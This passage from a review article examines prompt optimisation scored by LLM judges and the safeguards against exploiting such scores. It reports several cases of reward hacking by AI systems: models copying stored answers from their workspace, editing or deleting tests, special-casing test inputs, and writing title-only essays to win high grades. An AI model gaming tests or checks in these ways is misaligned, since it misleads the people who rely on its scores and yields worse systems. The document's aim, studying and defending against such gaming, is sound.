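| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

All eight prompts still showed a gain when the other judge scored them. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained 6.7 points on average with the strict judge, while prompts tuned to the strict judge gained 3.1 with the lenient one.

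Elganayni and colleagues conclude that prompts tuned to lenient judges transfer better than those tuned to strict ones. They found that the strict judge's criticism led to narrow rules, some about a single type of company or criminal offence, while the lenient judge's led to general structures, such as listing the issues, citing the law, analysing each issue and stating a conclusion.

The figures could also mean simply that the searches with the lenient judge found better prompts. For three of the four task models, the prompt tuned to the lenient judge beat the one tuned to the strict judge even when the strict judge did the scoring. This could be due to leniency, some other difference between the judges, or chance, since there was only one search for each combination. The standard errors of about half a point account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between searches.

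A combined judge did less well. Elganayni and colleagues tuned one prompt for Qwen3-32B to the lowest score from three judges, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The prompt gained 0.8 points by that measure and 1.0 with the lenient judge alone, but lost 0.8 with the strict one. They suggest that the judges' criticisms conflicted, with one calling for more and another for less. The lowest score also misses any improvement that doesn't raise the harshest judge's score.

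### When a gain under one judge is real

A gain under one judge can come from luck on the selection examples, a flaw specific to that judge, a flaw that other judges share, or better outputs. Testing on new questions with the same judge removes the luck and exposes answers copied from the training examples. As Wahi points out, it doesn't detect a shortcut that works on that judge for every question, so a different judge is needed.

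Lumer and colleagues used both checks on their research agent. GEPA's prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used for selection, but by 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics, about three-fifths less. They attribute this loss to selection on a small set with a noisy judge. The remaining gain persisted when a judge from another model family scored the outputs, and searches with three different random seeds all produced significant gains.

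Much of this gain came from general rules that people can read and assess. The rules may still not improve the reports, because a readable rule can also exploit the judge.

Gains that shrink under a second judge are harder to interpret. In the legal experiment, six of the eight gains were smaller with the other judge. The prompts may have partly exploited the judge they were tuned to, or the second judge may use its scale differently and give fewer points for the same improvement. Comparing two prompts under both judges avoids much of this problem, because a difference in scale affects the size of a lead more than which prompt leads. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* gives fairly good evidence of this kind for its own prompts, which stayed ahead of SPO's with all five judges.

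Judges can share an error, so it also helps to read the answers, as Elganayni and colleagues did for ten questions. The new answers were more detailed and legally plausible, and in one case the old prompt had kept the model from considering the right law. But all the improved answers were also longer, and a preference for length shared by the judges could explain part of the gains.

They had also picked the ten questions with the largest gains, where the new prompt helped most but also where the judge is most likely to have erred in its favour. A random sample would be fairer. Lawyers could compare the old and new answers without knowing which prompt had produced each, and the answers in some pairs could be held to a fixed length.

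## Safeguards against exploitation of the score

Expert comparisons are too slow to repeat in every round of a search, so an optimiser also needs safeguards that run automatically. Wahi's field report of September 2026 gives the fullest account of these safeguards and also describes the deleted-rubric incident. Over several months, Wahi ran prompt optimisers on ten evaluation suites, each a set of test cases for one task. Two suites cover commercial contracts, with 47 and 100 cases. Seven check contract clauses against company policies, with 9 to 19 cases each, and one rates the quality of code in 54 directories.

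### Four classes of failure

Wahi sorts eleven failures into four classes: biased judging, faults in the metric or the test program, wrong labels, and reward hacking.

The judge of code quality was lenient, giving one backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praising its conventional style. A human expert gave the service 1. It allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. Prompts that Elganayni and colleagues tuned to a lenient judge also scored higher under a strict one, so leniency doesn't always mislead an optimiser. But this judge was lenient about a particular kind of defect, so selecting prompts by its scores would favour those that produce tidy code with memory leaks.

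A fault in a scoring script penalised a good prompt. The optimiser had changed the prompt to ask for a list of findings instead of a single object. The task model returned a list and classified everything correctly, but the script could read only the old format and crashed. Such a crash either stops the run or gives the prompt a score of 0%.

The wrong label came from a program that imported reviewers' decisions. When a particular string was missing from a record, the program marked the clause as acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked required tax clauses but was labelled "compliant". The task model correctly reported the omission, and the judge counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the label but made the system worse.

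In the clearest case of reward hacking, the systems under test could open files, and they copied the expected answers from earlier test results left in their workspace. They scored 100% on the 47-case contract suite, but 68.1% after Wahi removed the old results and the file tools. Scores on five other suites fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9% after the same clean-up. When every candidate prompt scores 100%, an optimiser can't use the score to choose between them. Removing files would not have stopped the prompt described earlier, which raised a pass rate by copying the judge's vocabulary.

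### How Wahi's system accepts a change

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, splits the search between an orchestrator, which alone can run tests and edit the prompt, and three language model roles that see only the text it passes to them. A round works as follows:

1. A critic reads the failed training cases and explains what went wrong, without suggesting any wording.
2. A writer turns the explanation into a patch, a short list of edits to the prompt.
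3. The orchestrator runs four mechanical checks on the patch.
4. An auditor, also a language model, reads the patch and judges whether its rules would hold for new cases.
5. The orchestrator applies the patch and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate falls and further repairs don't help, it restores the old prompt.

Let $M$ be 1 if the patch passes the mechanical checks and $T$ be 1 if the auditor approves it, and let both be 0 otherwise. A patch that turns prompt $p$ into $p'$ survives only if

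$$M\,T=1\quad\text{and}\quad \hat S(p')\ge\hat S(p)$$

The auditor therefore can't override a failed mechanical check. Wahi is meant to use the language model as an adviser whose approval is never enough to accept a patch. The score condition partly defeats this purpose, because in the two contract suites an LLM judge decides whether each case passes, and $\hat S$ is an average of its verdicts. A patch that exploits the judge's errors passes step 5 easily. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same limit in systems that use a verifier to improve themselves, where the loop removes only the errors that the verifier can detect.

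### What each safeguard catches

Isolated test runs prevent the task model from copying stored answers, because it has no file access and the workspace holds no old results. They don't protect against wrong labels or prompts that imitate the judge's wording. Isolation can also lower scores that don't depend on copying. Four cases timed out because the prompt told the model to read a reference file it could no longer open. Some of the 32-point drop on the contract suite may come from the missing tools, in which case 68.1% understates what the system could score without copying.

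Separating the roles stops a single model from writing, approving and applying a change. It also keeps the writer from looking for answers in the test environment. The auditor checks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for whether each new rule would still be right if every test case were replaced. For example, a limit on contract length passes if it comes from a published standard, but not if the writer inferred it from three failed cases. This review is similar to the reading of prompts for exploits that Biddulph and Carroll tested, and has a similar weakness, since nobody can tell from a prompt's text alone how it will behave. The auditor approved six patches that then lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. The writer also retains the auditor's objections for up to three attempts, so a patch that passes on the third may only be better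 at getting through the audit.

The mechanical checks are simple rules that a program can apply without a language model:

- The patch adds at most one worked example.
- It makes at most two edits to the instructions, or five if the critic has called for restructuring.
- It contains no known phrase that tells the task model to read files, browse or run commands.
- The patched prompt can still be parsed, and the output format it declares has not changed.

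The format check would have stopped the change from an object to a list. But the phrase list can miss a request for file access that is worded differently, and none of the four rules detects an instruction to use vocabulary the judge favours. The checks can also reject harmless patches. The writer's instructions allowed three new examples per patch while the check allowed one, and this mismatch caused both rejections for too many examples.

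Frozen held-out cases reveal prompts that are overfitted to the training cases. The orchestrator splits a suite once, never shows the held-out cases to the three roles, and records only the held-out pass rate. It warns when the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not. Like the audit sets discussed earlier, these cases can't reveal an exploit that works on every case. PROCTOR also skips the split for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which leaves all seven policy suites without this protection.

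On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim that the gains generalise. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often moved the result by one case.

Planted cases have a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi found the idea by accident, when a mistake in one contract case required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Systems that had copied the stored answers passed the case, which exposed them. Wahi now plants such a case on purpose and treats a score of 100% as a reason to look for leaked answers. Checking whether a system passes the planted case is safer, because a system that copies most answers but misses one real case scores below 100%. The planted case should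 also stay out of the failures shown to the critic, or the writer may add a rule that produces the absurd answer.

A planted case doesn't detect a judge swayed by flattery or a wrong label elsewhere in the suite. One planted case may also be too few. If a prompt leads the model to cheat on 10% of cases, one planted case has a 10% chance of revealing it, while 20 have an 88% chance.

These safeguards use far fewer tokens than the tests. In one run on the 100-case suite, the critic, writer and auditor used about 15,000 tokens, while the test cases used about 45 million.

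### How far the field report can be trusted

Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds. Six were reversals after the pass rate fell, three concerned instructions to use tools, two were the patches with too many examples, and one was a pass on the planted case. The last was the deleted rubric, but Wahi reports that the search had promoted that prompt and a person caught it. The safeguards therefore automatically stopped fewer than 13 harmful changes.

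No run compares the same search with and without the safeguards, or tests one of them alone. One author collected all the evidence, on private systems, with models from a single family. Each pass rate comes from one run, and most suites are so small that one case changes it by more than 5 points. In a later paper, Wahi describes two of the incidents as evidence of exploitation and lost capability, not as a controlled estimate. The incidents are convincing examples of what can go wrong, but they provide little evidence on how often it does or how much the safeguards help.

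### Independent tests of planted cases and cheating checks

Programming experiments provide stronger evidence for using planted cases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the unit tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. A model that passes has taken a shortcut, such as editing the test or adding a special case for 7. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests.

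The wording of the prompt had a large effect on cheating. On impossible versions of a set of shorter programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a stricter one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The prompts made no significant difference on the original, solvable tasks. An optimiser that scored prompts only on solvable tasks would not favour the strict prompt, and one that also counted passes on impossible tasks as successes would favour the loose one. Passes on deliberately impossible tasks should therefore count against a prompt.

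Zhong and colleagues also tested limiting the model's access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating on the bug-fixing tasks to nearly zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell. Read-only access restored that performance and prevented the model from editing the tests, but the model could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

Mechanical checks aren't always better than a judge at detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and LLM judges on programming agents' solutions to 154 problems. In three cases, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the hidden tests with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. The file check flagged six runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had deleted the test script, although its solutions were correct. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1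 made no errors as a judge. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged. The results favour requiring approval from both mechanical checks and a judge, as PROCTOR does.

### Rewriting a judge's rubric

If a judge is biased, the obvious remedy is to improve its instructions. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the judge of code quality and compared its overall ratings with the reference ratings for 54 directories:

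| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each grade | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the grade for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the grade for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the grade, with the rubric unchanged | 28 | 0.57 |

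Four rounds of rewriting brought no improvement. In round 6, Wahi changed only the order of the output. A language model writes from beginning to end, so reasons written after the grade can't influence it and may only justify it. Wahi concludes that constraints on what a model can do work better than requests in a rubric.

The table only weakly supports such a general rule. Round 6 matched the reference ratings for five more directories than round 5 but only three more than the original rubric, and each round ran once. On the 15 directories used for tuning, the final prompt matched 12 ratings (80%). If those are the 15 that engineers rated, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). The prompt may have overfitted to the 15, or the model that rated the other 39 may have applied a different standard from the engineers.

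Rewriting has worked elsewhere. Zhen and colleagues brought judges closer to human grades by asking people to grade the examples the judge was least certain about. Wahi's revisions targeted defects that the judge had missed, and a rule about one kind of leak can affect only the few directories that contain such a leak.

Wahi also proposes a judge with four roles. One lists the facts, one argues for a high grade, one argues for a low grade, and one decides. Proven defects would automatically limit the grade. This would take four model calls instead of one, and Wahi hasn't tested it.

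### Scorers revised during the search

An optimiser can exploit any flaw in a fixed rubric for the whole search. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tried changing the rubric during training. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization, trains a small model on grades from a larger judge. At regular intervals, another model reads recent outputs, their grades and the current rubric. It looks for loopholes, drafts more detailed criteria and merges the drafts into a new rubric.

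In the main experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write essays. The judge had either 32 or 72 billion parameters, and the rubric changed about 40 times. GPT-4o then compared essays from the finished models, and Kim and colleagues turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, on which a lead of $\Delta$ points implies a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

| Rubric used in training | 32B judge | 72B judge |
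|---|---|---|
| Revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, simple starting version | 984 | 1111 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

The revised rubric's lead over the best fixed rubric implies a win rate of 62% with the smaller judge and 68% with the larger one. With the experts' rubric and the larger judge, the model learned to write only a title, which often scored 4 or 5 out of 5, and it ended up worse than the untrained model. Title-only answers also appeared while the rubric was being revised, but the revisions corrected them.

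The gains were smaller elsewhere. On competition mathematics, accuracy was 50.4% with revised rubrics and 49.3% with the best fixed one. On summaries of legislation, GPT-4o preferred a model trained with a fixed rubric that GPT-4o had helped refine before training. Kim and colleagues suspect GPT-4o favoured outputs shaped by its own rubric.

These experiments changed a model's weights, so they don't show how well the method would select prompts. Later rubrics also gave the same essays lower grades, so a prompt optimiser couldn't directly compare scores from different rubrics. Suppose the incumbent scored 80 under the old rubric, and a better prompt scores 74 under a stricter one. The optimiser will reject the better prompt unless it regrades the incumbent's outputs under the new one. With 20 prompts in the pool and 100 examples, regrading takes 2,000 judge calls for each new rubric, but no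 new runs of the task model.

Kim and colleagues' result is consistent with Wahi's six rounds, because Wahi measured agreement on a fixed set of directories, while Kim and colleagues repaired loopholes as the trained model found them. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that a scorer needs testing on the outputs that appear during optimisation, because accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show whether it can still tell new outputs apart. But automatic revision can damage a rubric, as the deleted rubric showed. A small fixed set of human grades would help catch a harmful revision before it affects the search.

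*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a scorer that takes less compute to run. One model writes criteria for each question, and a frozen judge with only 0.6 billion parameters applies them, but the model that writes the criteria must be trained.

### Panels of judges

Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake if they don't all make it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people.

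If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.2. Five judges already provide 2.0, so the last four add almost nothing. Using different developers didn't solve the problem, since the most similar errors came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

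The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 67.5% for the average one. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. So a panel is useful mainly when the best judge is unknown, and a modest set of labelled examples might identify that judge for less than nine times the judging cost. Asking for reasoning before the answer, which had seemed to help Wahi's judge, lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2% and made its judges' errors more alike.

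Kohli's datasets deliberately include items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. For prompt selection, shared errors matter most when they favour one candidate prompt over another, and Kohli didn't measure whether they do. Panels, like ensembles of reward models, can't correct a bias that every member shares.

A panel costs less when it only audits the search. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with one judge and checked the results with three stronger ones. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three auditors rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.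 The audit needs three calls to expensive models for every criterion of every answer, so 300 questions with ten criteria each would require 9,000 calls per checkpoint.

One outside judge may be enough for a final check. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different family than the judges in their search. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. One author also labelled 48 citations without seeing any judge's verdict, and Claude's verdicts matched these labels at least as often as the original judges' did.

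More or better judges can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty scorers, reports that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric mostly gave credit for including content. A prompt optimiser can check for the same fault by having a judge compare the old and new prompts' outputs without the rubric. If the judge prefers the old outputs, the rubric probably omits something that matters, and a person needs to read both sets to find out what.
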